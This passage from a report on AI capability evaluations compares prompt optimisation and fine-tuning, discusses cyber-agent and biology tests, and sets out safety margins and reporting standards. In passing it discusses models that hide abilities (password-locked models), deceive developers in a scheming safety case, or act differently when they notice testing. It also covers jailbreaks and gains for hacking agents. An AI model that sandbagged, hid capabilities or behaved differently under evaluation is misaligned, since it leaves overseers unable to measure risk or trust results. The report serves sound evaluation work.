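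*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) shows how much the gain from a prompt depends on who or what writes it. The study used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights stayed fixed. On a set of puzzles, the writer's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 5.5 points before training and 16.8 points after. The trained writer beat GEPA on two of three benchmarks and did worse on the third.

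All of this counts as prompt gain for gpt-oss-20b, although obtaining it required training a model. The method only needs to query the tested model and see its answers, so a user who cannot change a hosted model's weights could still use training to find better prompts for it. An evaluator who measured the prompt gain with a weaker search would underestimate what this user could achieve.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether prompts optimised for one set of weights work on another. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. If most of a prompt's benefit carries over to another company's model, much of it could also survive fine-tuning. But narrow training can make a model ignore instructions, and testing prompts across two general-purpose models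 would not detect that effect.

### Cyber agents with eight GPU-hours

In cybersecurity, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing prompting and fine-tuning on equal terms. The study tested several methods of improving an agent, each with the same budget of eight hours on one high-end processor (less than $36). The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and attempted capture-the-flag challenges from InterCode CTF, a set written for high-school students. The study used 54 challenges for development and kept 36 for testing.

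| Method | What changes | Source of feedback | Attempts per test challenge within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing | Test challenges | Up to 33 |
| Prompt refinement | The task prompt, rewritten after each failure | Test challenges | Up to 15 |
| Self-training | The weights, using 33 successful attempts | Development challenges | Up to 3 |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold's sequence of steps | Development challenges | Up to 3 |

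They also tried allowing more rounds of commands per attempt. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Prompt refinement was the most effective method.

This doesn't mean that prompting brought out more ability than training. The refined prompts were specific to each test challenge, and the agent received credit if any attempt succeeded, so some of the improvement over 58% came from having up to 15 attempts instead of one. Prompt refinement also beat repeated attempts under an unchanged prompt, which is a fairer comparison, but by a smaller margin. Self-training used most of its eight hours before the test began. Collecting the successful attempts, training on them and running the test once took 7.1 hours.

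The comparison does show how an attacker could best use this budget, which depends on the target. When the attacker can reset the target or work on a copy of it, they can try many times, and prompt refinement looks best. A live system may lock an account after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt for such targets. Refining the prompt after each failure then doesn't help, but self-training and workflow refinement still can, because they happen before the first attempt.

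Wei and colleagues did not combine prompt refinement with self-training, so they did not measure the joint effect. After ten passes over the training data, the model solved more development challenges on its first attempt but gained less from additional attempts, because its answers had become less varied. Prompt refinement also relies on trying something different after each failure, so it might help the self-trained model less than the starting model.

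If the 36 test challenges are treated as a sample from a larger set, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 8 points. The study's confidence intervals cover variation between attempts but not variation from the choice of challenges. Measuring an interaction of a few points between prompting and fine-tuning would take far more challenges.

A true four-cell comparison would have required Wei and colleagues to search for one general prompt on the development challenges, then run both that prompt and the plain prompt on both sets of weights with the same number of attempts. Because the self-trained weights already exist, this would probably require only slightly more resources than the original study.

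### Fine-tuning gains on hacking challenges

Other cyber studies measure fine-tuning under a single prompt and scaffold, which fills two cells. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on 9,464 records of solved challenges, all simulated by another language model, and tested them on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 22.0% to 33.4%.

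Two of their results on InterCode CTF show why such a gain is hard to interpret without the prompt column:

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Before | After | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 68.1% | 71.4% | 3.3 points |
| SWE-agent-LM | 34.1% | 71.4% | 37.3 points |

SWE-agent-LM is related to Qwen2.5-Instruct, but its developers had already trained it to repair software. The two models ended with the same score, so nearly all of the difference in their gains comes from their starting scores. SWE-agent-LM may have started so low because its earlier training had made it rely on another scaffold's commands and format. The fine-tuning records matched the format of the scaffold that Zhuo and colleagues used for testing, so fine-tuning would have corrected this. A prompt with a few worked examples might also have corrected some of it, in which case fine-tuning would have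 added much less than 37 points under that prompt.

The amount of training data seems to have mattered less than one might expect. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that training Qwen3-14B on 486 successful attempts in working environments raised its InterCode CTF score by 11.0 points, to 71.4%. Zhuo and colleagues raised the same model's score from the same starting point to 73.6% by training on about 20 times as many simulated records.

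In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on code-breaking challenges with and without hints, and tested it with and without them. A hint makes the challenge easier by pointing the model towards the solution, whereas an optimised prompt is meant to draw out more of the model's capability on the same challenge. Hints therefore can't replace the optimised prompt in a four-cell comparison.

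Their training records are more informative about overlap because they track several kinds of improvement separately. The share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within the first 50 of about 250 training steps. The share of challenges solved rose gradually from 10% to 30%. If only correctly formatted answers could count as solved, the share of those answers that were solutions rose from 25% to 37.5%. On that assumption, better formatting doubled the solve rate and better solutions raised it by a further half, which together account for the threefold improvement.

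The share of correctly formatted tool calls, by contrast, stayed at about 95% throughout. Muzsai and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which they had written to produce valid tool calls from the start. Training could therefore barely improve the share. With a worse prompt, the same training would probably have shown a larger gain.

### How far harmless tasks can stand in

Evaluators therefore have complete comparisons for harmless tasks but only partial ones for dangerous domains. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the most detailed in biology, varied the weights and tools but did not search for a better prompt. All of the main results from Soylu and colleagues took about 75 hours of processor time, so computing time alone does not explain the gap, at least for small models.

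The results on harmless tasks show that adding the separate gains from prompting and fine-tuning can overestimate or underestimate their combined gain by several points, and that the error varies by model even when the task and methods stay the same. The reasons are not specific to the subject. A prompt that produces more correct answers to train on would help in virology for the same reason that it helps with Wikipedia questions.

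The size of the interaction is much less likely to carry over to dangerous domains. Models rarely refuse to sort bank messages but often refuse questions about pathogens, and when they do, the gains from a jailbreak and from anti-refusal training would overlap heavily. Developers may also have filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Fine-tuning could then supply facts that no reasonable prompt can bring out, so the gains from prompting and fine-tuning might overlap less than on a harmless task where the model already has the knowledge.

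METR raised a related doubt about its own tasks, only two of which came from a hacking site. OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 for work like the harmless tasks, so abilities relevant to real threats might be easier to improve. The small gain from METR's scaffolding could therefore understate what the same effort would add on a dangerous task.

Harmless tasks are a better substitute for dangerous ones in cybersecurity than in biology. Capture-the-flag challenges and ordinary programming problems both require a model to write commands, read the output and recover from errors, and a program can check the result of each. An evaluator could run all four combinations of prompt and weights on debugging tasks, with the same model and methods as the planned cyber test, to see whether the tuned model still follows the optimised prompt. Laboratory troubleshooting has no equally close substitute. Questions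 about harmless organisms would match the format and much of the reasoning, but they wouldn't show how the model responds to a topic that its developer has trained it to avoid.

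## Capability estimates when the elicitation method is uncertain

In the running example, the tuned weights with the optimised prompt score 60% on 200 questions. Suppose the company treats 65% as dangerous. The model's true score could be above 65% because the 200 questions happened to be hard, or because nobody has yet tried the prompt or training method that would raise it. Testing on more questions would reduce only the first uncertainty.

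### Sampling error and untried methods

A score of 60% on 200 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, so with sampling error alone, the model's true score could be above a 65% threshold. Under METR's example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, if the interval includes the threshold, evaluators either keep running tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. If the score stayed at 60%, about 370 independent questions in total would bring the top of the interval below 65%.

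A confidence interval describes how scores would vary if the evaluators applied the same method to similar questions. It does not account for methods they have not tried, so it can be narrow even when the method is badly wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case from SecEval, a cybersecurity test that limited answers to five tokens. The service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed, and the model's score of 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right option. With the limit raised to 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the confidence interval around 0.3% would have ended below 1%.

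### When a score is a lower bound

Evaluators often describe the best score they found as a lower bound on capability. B(a) was defined earlier as the highest score that actor a can reach with any combination of weights, prompt and other conditions available to them, so the score from any combination the evaluator tests is a lower bound on B(a), as long as the actor could obtain that combination too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard a completed task as conclusive evidence that the model can do it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds a formal model of testing on the same idea. After allowing for sampling error, the safer claim in the running example is "at least 53%".

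Even that claim fails if the model scored points without having the ability being tested. It may have seen the answers in training, cheated, or practised on questions too similar to the test. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result unless the evaluator retests the top-scoring setup on new questions. Suppose the model had memorised the answers to 15 of the 120 questions it got right. Without those questions, its score would be 105 out of 185, or 57%.

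METR's elicitation guidelines recommend excluding memorised tasks only when there is specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution or a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task. An unusually high score alone is not enough, because METR worries that evaluators could otherwise lower a model's result by declaring its successes spurious.

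Test conditions can also be more favorable than an attacker's. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. A novice with a laboratory question usually can't give the model that feedback, so the higher score is not a lower bound on what the model can do for the novice.

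A valid score is a lower bound on capability only for questions like those in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that developers can train on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark. A model could therefore be better at benchmarks than at the messier work of a real attack.

### Why upper bounds are harder

An upper bound on capability is a claim about every method the actor could use, including methods nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish one, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's full capability. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software memory errors in the CyberSecEval 2 test. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

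*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. This one relied on the model lacking the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to deceive its developers. The reviewers developed a counterargument that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes release.

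The problem is more manageable for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a team better at elicitation than the attackers could in principle set an upper limit on the capability those attackers could elicit, as in the earlier example of the 100 contractors. But the evaluators still need some reason to think their search was good enough.

### Scores that stop rising

One common reason is that more effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues, working at UK AISI, measured this for inference compute. They calculated how fast each model's score was still rising at the largest token budget they allowed:

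g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points at a given token budget, and g is the gain in y per tenfold increase in tokens. If doubling the budget raised a score from 58% to 60%, g would be 2 / log₁₀ 2, or about 6.6 points. A curve counted as flat if g was below 1.

All ten models were still improving on 71 capture-the-flag challenges when the evaluation stopped at 50 million tokens per attempt, so McFadyen and colleagues call the scores "budget-censored lower bounds". On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 points on average.

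If scores stay flat as the token budget grows, this is evidence of a limit only for the tested method. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the budget of a single run from about 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the 10 million tokens among ten runs and counted a success if any run beat the median score, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit fully, a user would need some way to recognise the best answer, but the small gain from extending a single run did not show that the models had reached their limit.

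The token budget at which scores level off also varies between models, and estimates of it become outdated. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench. In 2024, METR's agents levelled off by 500,000 tokens on METR's own tasks. In the AISI study, which used different tasks and newer models, cyber scores were still rising at 100 times that budget.

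The same caution applies to a team that runs out of ideas. METR considers a month of unsuccessful work by a developer's team "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. It adds that the team might have missed a simple trick, and that general progress could make the gains easier later. If one idea in 50 would raise the score substantially, a team that tries 30 independent ideas has a 55% chance of missing all the good ones, and outsiders who try 100 between them have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

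### Agreement between prompting and fine-tuning

If prompting and fine-tuning produce similar scores, an evaluator might infer that both have reached the model's limit. This inference is stronger if the two methods fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a much higher capability. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If the same cause always makes both fail, the chance is still 20%, and their agreement is no better evidence of the model's limit than either score alone.

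Some causes of low scores affect only one method. Poor demonstrations or a LoRA correction that is too small can hold back a tuned model, and neither would stop a prompt from working on the starting weights. But evaluators usually run both methods with the same scaffold, token limit and grader, so a flaw in any of these can lower both scores. The five-token limit in SecEval, for example, would have kept both near zero.

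Prompting and supervised fine-tuning are also both limited by what people know about the task. Redwood Research points out that a model's best strategy may be one its evaluators would not guess. Evaluators could not describe such a strategy in a prompt or demonstrate it in training data. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of new kinds of security vulnerability, for which no training examples exist. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody demonstrated, so agreement between prompting and reinforcement learning is better evidence than agreement between prompting and supervised fine-tuning. However, the space of strategies may be too large for reinforcement learning to search.

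Two methods can also get similar scores by solving different questions. If each solves 120 of 200 questions but only 90 are the same, the model has solved 150 questions, or 75%, under at least one method. In the running example, the optimised prompt and fine-tuning score 60% together, but 45% and 50% alone. The difference between the two separate scores is well within the noise, so an evaluator who saw only those might wrongly conclude that the limit is about 50%. Before treating similar scores as evidence of the model's limit, evaluators should check that combining the methods adds little and that both leave mostly the same questions unsolved.

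### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can also test their elicitation method on a model whose hidden ability they know, such as a password-locked model. If the method fails to recover the ability, it is inadequate. If it succeeds, they still have to argue that it would work as well on the model they want to evaluate.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why an elicitation method that recovers deliberately hidden abilities might not recover others. Researchers built all the tested models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform during ordinary training might do so through a different mechanism. The test also covers only abilities that someone has already seen the model use, because researchers could not hide an ability that no known method brings out and then check whether they had recovered it.

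There is some reason to expect an elicitation method's success on one deliberately underperforming model to carry over to another. Such a model has to follow an extra rule, and Redwood Research argues that training could probably remove a simple rule with few examples, whatever its origin. Success on several models that underperform in different ways would support this expectation. It would be weaker evidence about ordinary elicitation failures, where there may be no such rule to remove and the model needs a better approach to the task.

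### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's guidelines are meant to let evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. METR wrote them mainly for tests of autonomous agents, but intended the process to work for other capabilities. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

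The process begins with basic elicitation, in which evaluators fine-tune the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They give it a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as using the tools correctly, probably needs more elicitation work.

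The evaluators then read the failed attempts on a set of development tasks and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, correct it by hand and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |
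| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical point | Try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any set of tasks. An attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot the failure, and it tends to recur in the same direction, such as a model always underestimating how hard tasks are. A tradeoff is easy to fix on one task, but the same fix may cause problems on another. For instance, telling the model to check less would save tokens on long tasks but cause mistakes on short ones.

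The evaluators repeat this work until they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure or fixed the top five and seen new types emerge. They then run the final test on separate tasks.

How evaluators count failures can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the running example, the model fails 80 of 200 questions. Suppose 10 of those failures are spurious, 12 are tradeoffs and 58 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 60% to 65%, and counting the tradeoffs as well raises it to 71%. These higher scores probably overstate the model's ability, since some of the repaired attempts would still have produced wrong answers. If the model got the 10 spurious cases right as often as the other 190, about six would succeed and the score would be 63%. Evaluators can avoid this guess by rerunning the repaired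 attempts.

Evaluators look for signs that the result is misleading. A model that fails many easy tasks may need better elicitation, while success on a few very hard tasks may be luck. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final test suggests overfitting. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar reference model.

Finally, the evaluators declare in a report that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. They do not have to rule out every possible improvement. METR suggests that a second team later try to beat the result, which would test the declaration.

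Under METR's protocol, the company also adjusts the score before comparing it with a threshold. The adjustment accounts for what could happen after the company's decision, such as other people fine-tuning the model further if the company publishes the weights. METR did not give a general rule for how large the adjustment should be.

### Safety margins

This adjustment is usually a safety margin. The company acts at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous, to allow for gains that its evaluators missed or that others will discover later. With a danger threshold of 65% and a margin of 8 points, the company would act at 57%, so a model scoring 60% would trigger protections.

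Evaluators build some margins into the scoring. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks.

A company could base its margin on how much outsiders later raised the scores of its earlier models. Suppose those gains were 2, 3, 5, 8 and 15 points for its last five models. A margin of 6.6 points, the average, would have been too small for two of the five. If the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, there is a one in six chance that it will be the largest of the six, so even a margin of 15 points might be too small. The company would need records from 19 earlier models to reduce that chance to 5%.

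METR intended its 2024 experiments to provide rough figures for such a margin. Its prompts, tools and action selection raised a score from 30% to 38%. METR thought the estimate could be too high because it had chosen tasks on which its agents were likely to differ. The estimate could also be too low, because METR had left out obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that generates the agent's actions.

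To apply such a gain to another model, an evaluator must also choose whether to add percentage points or multiply the odds. For a model that starts at 60%, adding 8 points and multiplying the odds by the factor from METR's experiment both give 68%. For a model that starts at 5%, adding the points gives 13%, while multiplying the odds gives 7%.

The margin also has to last until the company can act again. For published weights, it has to cover years of improvements by other people. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that it is hard to rule out that later scaffolds could make even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, dangerous, so arguments based on inability need a large margin.

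Developers do not always show that their elicitation is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 50% on justifying that its elicitation matched what attackers might do. The developer said it intended to elicit thoroughly and acknowledged the need for caution, but did not explain why its methods were comprehensive enough.

### Compute-equivalent gain

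Points on one test cannot be compared directly with points on another. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. The calculation has four steps:

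1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score p* with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues examined a method of training a checking model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. The method raised accuracy by about 8 points compared with judging only the final answer. Without it, a model trained with roughly 200 times more compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, the method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

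"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures come from published results on older models, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their techniques look best. A CEG can also be high because extra training compute barely improves performance on that test. The estimate for one fine-tuned mathematics model that chose its most common answer was 1,200,000, which reflects the fitted curve more than the technique's effect.

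A company could use the CEG to set a margin by estimating how the model would score if trained with that many times the compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points on the running example's test, a CEG of 5 adds 12 × log₁₀ 5, or about 8 points, and a CEG of 20 adds about 16. The adjusted score would be 68% or 76%. These adjustments may count some gains twice, since the original 60% already includes gains from an optimised prompt and fine-tuning.

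The company also cannot simply multiply the CEGs of several techniques, because their effects may overlap. In the mathematics example, adding the vote for the most common answer raised the estimated CEG from 5 to 6 on one test and from 67 to 2,400 on another. When developers added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a programming system, three of the additions slightly lowered the score.

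Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining several techniques on the same task, but found too few studies to measure them. Eli and Joel, who tried to extend the analysis over time for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, also concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments on combined techniques were a priority.

### Whether margins are too small or too large

One argument that margins are too small is that scores can jump suddenly. No margin based on typical gains would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%. A margin based on how older models responded to extra compute could also be too small for their successors. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably.

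Automated tests can leave out help that an attacker would give the model. An agent may fail a task because it can't get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs, even though a person could solve it in seconds. *Open-World Evaluations* notes that evaluators can remove such obstacles by hand in a few long trials but not across hundreds of tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart object that a margin gives warning only if a model shows some weaker ability well before it becomes dangerous. If a new elicitation method improves the weaker and the dangerous ability at once, the model could cross the whole margin between two evaluations.

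Cautious adjustments can also add up to an overestimate. Suppose the evaluators in the running example count 10 spurious failures as successes, which gives 65%. They then take the top of the confidence interval, about 72%, and add an 8-point margin to reach 80%. Each adjustment is defensible, but the result is 20 points above the measured score and assumes that every uncertainty turns out badly at once. The actor may also be less capable than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a state.

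The sudden jumps matter less to a thorough evaluation than they seem to. Anyone who read the failed SecEval attempts would have seen error messages instead of answers, so the 81-point rise shows the value of reading transcripts but doesn't justify an 81-point margin. METR's 8-point gain over a model already trained as an agent is a better guide to how much improvement remains after competent elicitation, but it comes from one family of models in 2024. There is good reason to use a larger margin or budget for current cyber tests, where scores were still rising at the largest budget. A test needs less of either once scores from several different methods have levelled off.

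Under METR's proposal, a company whose model crosses a cautious early threshold would often pause and build a better evaluation before paying for expensive protections. This is meant to limit the cost of a false alarm. A company under commercial pressure could design the new evaluation to produce the result it wants, so METR calls for independent experts to scrutinise it.

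## How to report elicited capability

Outside experts can scrutinise an evaluation only if they know how the evaluators got the score. In the running example, a developer could truthfully write, "The model scored 60%, below our danger threshold of 65%." A reader would not learn that the evaluators reached only 45% without changing the weights, or that the confidence interval around the 60% includes the threshold.

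### What a reader needs to know

The table lists what a report should contain and how a reader can use each item.

| Item | What to state | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The result in every cell the evaluators ran, with the number of questions and a confidence interval | How much each method adds, with and without the other |
| Empty cells | Which combinations nobody ran, and why | Whether an untested combination could beat the best score |
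| Effort | Staff time, prompts tried, training examples and computing cost for each method | Whether a gap between two gains could reflect a gap in effort |
| Refusals | The refusal rate in each cell, and the version of the model | How much of a gain could come from compliance |
| Conditions | Tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, token limit, attempts and filters | Whether an attacker could work under the same conditions |
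| Data | Which questions served for searching, training and final scoring, and who or what wrote the training answers | Whether memorised answers or a leaked prompt could have raised a score |
| Discards | The prompts, training runs and single attempts that the evaluators dropped, with reasons | How much of the best score could be luck |
| Actors | The kind of user that each score represents | Which safeguards would affect that user |

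The reason a cell is empty affects what readers can conclude from it. If a company refused to let outsiders fine-tune its model, the empty column shows nothing about the model. If the evaluators trained the model and its score collapsed, they should publish the low score and describe the run as a failure, because a blank would suggest that nobody had tried.

Evaluators also have to report how they combined several answers to the same question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this choice affects what a test measures. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, its average score is 30%. Its score is 83% if a question counts as solved when any of five answers is correct, and 16% if at least three of the five must be correct. An evaluator who used the average for the default prompt and the any-of-five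 rule for the optimised prompt would report a gain of 53 points even if the optimised prompt had no effect.

The Network recommends recording the model version, provider, evaluation code version and all settings for each run. It also recommends keeping complete logs of the model's answers and any grading model's decisions, and labeling each run as debugging, tuning or final scoring. A reviewer could use these logs to regrade the answers or count refusals that the evaluators missed.

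Two of the Network's other recommendations need a small addition for a four-cell comparison. The Network advises evaluators to check a grading model against human graders on a representative sample of answers. That sample should include answers from all four cells, because fine-tuning can change a model's writing style and the grading model may score the new style higher. The Network also asks evaluators to report when a model's output mentions that it is being tested, since the model may then behave differently. Evaluators should report the rate of these mentions separately for each cell, because an optimised prompt full of worked exam questions could make a test more obvious than the default prompt does.

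### A specimen statement

The statement below adds invented details to the running example. It begins with a table of scores.

| Prompt and weights | Score (95% interval) | Refusals | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, starting weights | 20% (14–26) | 12% | Casual user of the hosted model |
| Optimised prompt, starting weights | 45% (38–52) | 1% | Skilled user of the hosted model |
| Default prompt, tuned weights | 50% (43–57) | 0% | Novice who downloads weights that someone else has tuned |
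| Optimised prompt, tuned weights | 60% (53–67) | 0% | Skilled group that holds the weights |
| New prompt found for the tuned weights | Not run | Not run | The same group, after more work |

The text of the statement follows.

> The team tested the version intended for release, with the company's filters switched off. Every combination of prompt and weights was tested on the same 200 questions, with one answer per question, the highest reasoning effort, a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer and no tools. The team tried 40 prompts and trained the weights three times on 1,500 expert-written answers. It chose the best prompt and training run on 500 separate questions, which shared no material with the training answers or the final test. Each method took about 150 hours of staff time, and computing cost $400 for the prompt search and $6,000 for the training. The optimised prompt added 25 points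 (± 7) to the score of the starting weights and 10 points (± 8) to that of the tuned weights. Fine-tuning added 30 points (± 7) under the default prompt and 15 points (± 8) under the optimised one. The gains overlap by 15 points (interval 4 to 26). The team did not search for a new prompt on the tuned weights because the training finished two days before the deadline. With the optimised prompt and tuned weights, the model failed 80 questions. The team found easy fixes for 10 of these failures but did not rerun them; if all 10 had succeeded, the score would have been 65%. With the methods tried, users who cannot change the weights stay below the danger threshold of 65%, but the team cannot rule out that a group holding the weights would reach it.

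A reader who saw only the headline score, "60%, below our threshold of 65%", might accept both a hosted service and an open release. The full statement supports the hosted service, as long as the weights are secure, but gives the reader good reason to object to an open release.

Fewer refusals can't explain the whole gain from the optimised prompt. With the default prompt, the starting model refused 24 of the 200 questions. The optimised prompt produced 50 more correct answers, so at least 26 of these must have another cause, such as clearer instructions.

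Publishing all the cells also makes it harder to report only a convenient figure. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to play down the danger of stolen weights could report only that fine-tuning added 15 points, and a critic with the same results could report only that it added 30.

The specimen doesn't include a helpful-only version of the model, so a reader can't tell how much of the fine-tuning gain came from compliance and how much from learning about the subject. The prompt search and fine-tuning took equal staff time but cost very different amounts, so an attacker with $1,000 for computing could repeat the prompt search but not the fine-tuning.

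### What current standards and codes ask for

The Network's July 2026 guidance contains the most detailed advice on recording a prompt search. For each revision, evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also document any jailbreaking methods they tried and the effects. These records would contain nearly everything needed to report the prompt gain on the starting weights. But the recorded scores would come from the tuning questions, so evaluators would still have to run the default prompt on the final questions.

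The same guidance gives much less help with fine-tuning. It defines elicitation as any enhancement of a model's abilities after training, which includes fine-tuning. But the settings it lists for evaluators to record cover prompts, sampling, reasoning effort, the provider and safeguards, not changes to the weights. An evaluator could record all of them without mentioning that they have no fine-tuning results. The International Network also leaves agentic tests outside the document's scope, which excludes most cyber evaluations. It leaves out the interpretation of results too, so the document doesn't cover how to judge whether a score crosses a risk threshold.

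Much of the guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft describes voluntary practices for technical staff who test language models and agents, and one of its three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network still cited that draft in July.

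The Network credits AI 800-2 with three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use) and cost control. Comparability and external validity can conflict when an evaluator must choose between reusing a prompt and searching for a new one. The specimen's fifth row is reserved for the new search, so the evaluator can leave the prompt unchanged in the other four.

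NIST has since turned to studies that involve people. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November to 22 February. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", and uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than with, for example, an internet search. Participants in an uplift study usually write their own prompts, so the result depends on their skill as well as on the model. Researchers would need to report how much the participants knew about prompting and whether they received an optimised prompt or tuned weights.

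The European Union's code has stronger requirements on elicitation, but they apply to how companies carry out the tests. Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Its examples of how to do this include adapting test-time compute, scaffolding and tools, and "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering". The companies' elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and must also match how the companies expect customers to use it.

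The requirement to match misuse actors comes close to mandating separate scores. A company might consider one scenario in which a customer misuses a hosted model and another in which a state steals the weights. To match both actors, it would have to test both optimised prompts on the starting weights and tuned weights. But Appendix 3 mentions the two methods in a single phrase and does not require a result from each, so a company could apply both and record only the joint score.

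Other parts of the Code would produce some of the missing figures. A company that relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable must test it under adversarial pressure, for example with jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A jailbreak changes the prompt and a fine-tuning attack changes the weights, so a company that tests both already has part of a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. Companies must also give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

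The Code also has a rule that can give the wrong result if companies don't report elicitation. A company can treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one, and so avoid some of the work, if the new model scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks and meets other conditions, such as having no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Suppose the older model scored 45% with an optimised prompt and the new one scores 40% with the default prompt. The new model appears slightly weaker, but it might reach 60% after its own prompt search. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the older model. A simpler remedy is to test both models with the default prompt and again after equally long prompt searches.

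For chemical and biological tests, there is also STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard developed with outside experts. It is meant to help developers present benchmark results clearly and to help outsiders judge whether a model report has enough detail to assess the rigour of its tests.

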